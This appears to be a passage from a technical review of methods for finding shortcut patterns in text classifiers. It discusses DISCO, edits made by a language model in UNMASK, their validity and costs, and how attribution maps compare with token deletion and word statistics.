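*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) keeps a phrase and changes the text around it. It mines training data for frequent phrases and places them in contexts that the classifier treats as neutral. This tests whether a phrase is enough to produce a label, while removing the phrase tests whether the classifier needs it. For example, a film-review classifier kept predicting "negative" for texts containing "because he's". The method also reports legitimate evidence such as "the best movie", so a person still has to pick out the shortcuts.

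### Edits that change more than the pattern

The weakest point in UNMASK is that a language model may change more than the suspected shortcut when it rewrites a text. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted natural language inference edits and found that 45 kept the correct label. The other five were borderline, such as replacing "never" with "rarely".

Even a few such errors can matter. Before editing, the associated label was correct for every example. If the edits changed the correct label in 10% of the examples, a perfect classifier with no shortcuts should lower its probability for the old label from nearly 100% to nearly 0% in those examples. Its average across all the examples would fall by about 10 points, more than three times the threshold for confirming a pattern. Borderline changes should have less effect, but BERT's confirmed drops were only 7 to 15 points.

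RoBERTa partly serves as a control because it was tested on the same edited texts. The edits for the "no" or "none" pattern hardly affected it, so changed labels probably don't explain BERT's drop there. This comparison isn't possible for the six patterns that both models appear to use.

Edits also remove several patterns at once. A hypothesis with "no" or "none" always contains a negation word, so the fourth pattern in the table is a special case of the third. Three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap. The nine confirmed patterns are therefore not nine separate shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

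The classifiers had also seen the original examples in training, so any edit replaces a familiar text with a new one. Removing word overlap means rephrasing a sentence, which can also make the inference harder. Control edits that rephrase just as heavily but keep the pattern would measure both effects, but the protocol doesn't include them. When a program can make the edit, as with "7/10", it is safer to use one and leave every other word unchanged.

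### What a map adds to an edit

The rating experiment needs 3,200 runs of the classifier, including the unedited reviews. This takes a comparable amount of computation to one smoothed Integrated Gradients map with 2,500 gradient evaluations, since each evaluation takes more computation than a run. Using language models to write and check edits costs little. Ravuru and Srivastava paid about $9.54 for a full run on natural language inference, including $6.89 for generating the edits. Checking that the edits are valid takes more human time.

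A developer could also skip the maps and delete each token in turn. For a 200-token review, this takes 200 runs and directly measures the effect of each deletion. But it misses redundant cues, and testing every pair would take 19,900 runs. The developer can use Integrated Gradients to choose which pair to delete.

Mudrakarta and colleagues offer some evidence that maps can predict which edits will work. Their third system answers questions about a passage, and earlier researchers had tried to mislead it by adding a sentence to the passage. Across 1,000 attempts, the failure rate was 63% when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had a high attribution in the question, and 40% otherwise. However, an added sentence that repeats more of the question may be more misleading regardless of the attributions.

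It is unclear whether attribution maps find better candidates than other methods. On toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's patterns with the ten words most associated with the labels. Those words were all insults, while the patterns covered six of the eight identity groups in the dataset. They didn't test candidates from attribution maps. A map could point to a token that nobody would think to list, because it depends on the trained classifier, while word statistics and GPT-4o's proposals come from the data alone.

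Maps can also help when an edit changes only some predictions. In the invented example, changing the rating to "3/10" left 62% of the predictions unchanged. Comparing maps of those reviews with maps of the reviews whose predictions flipped might show which words outweighed the rating, and the developer could delete those words next.
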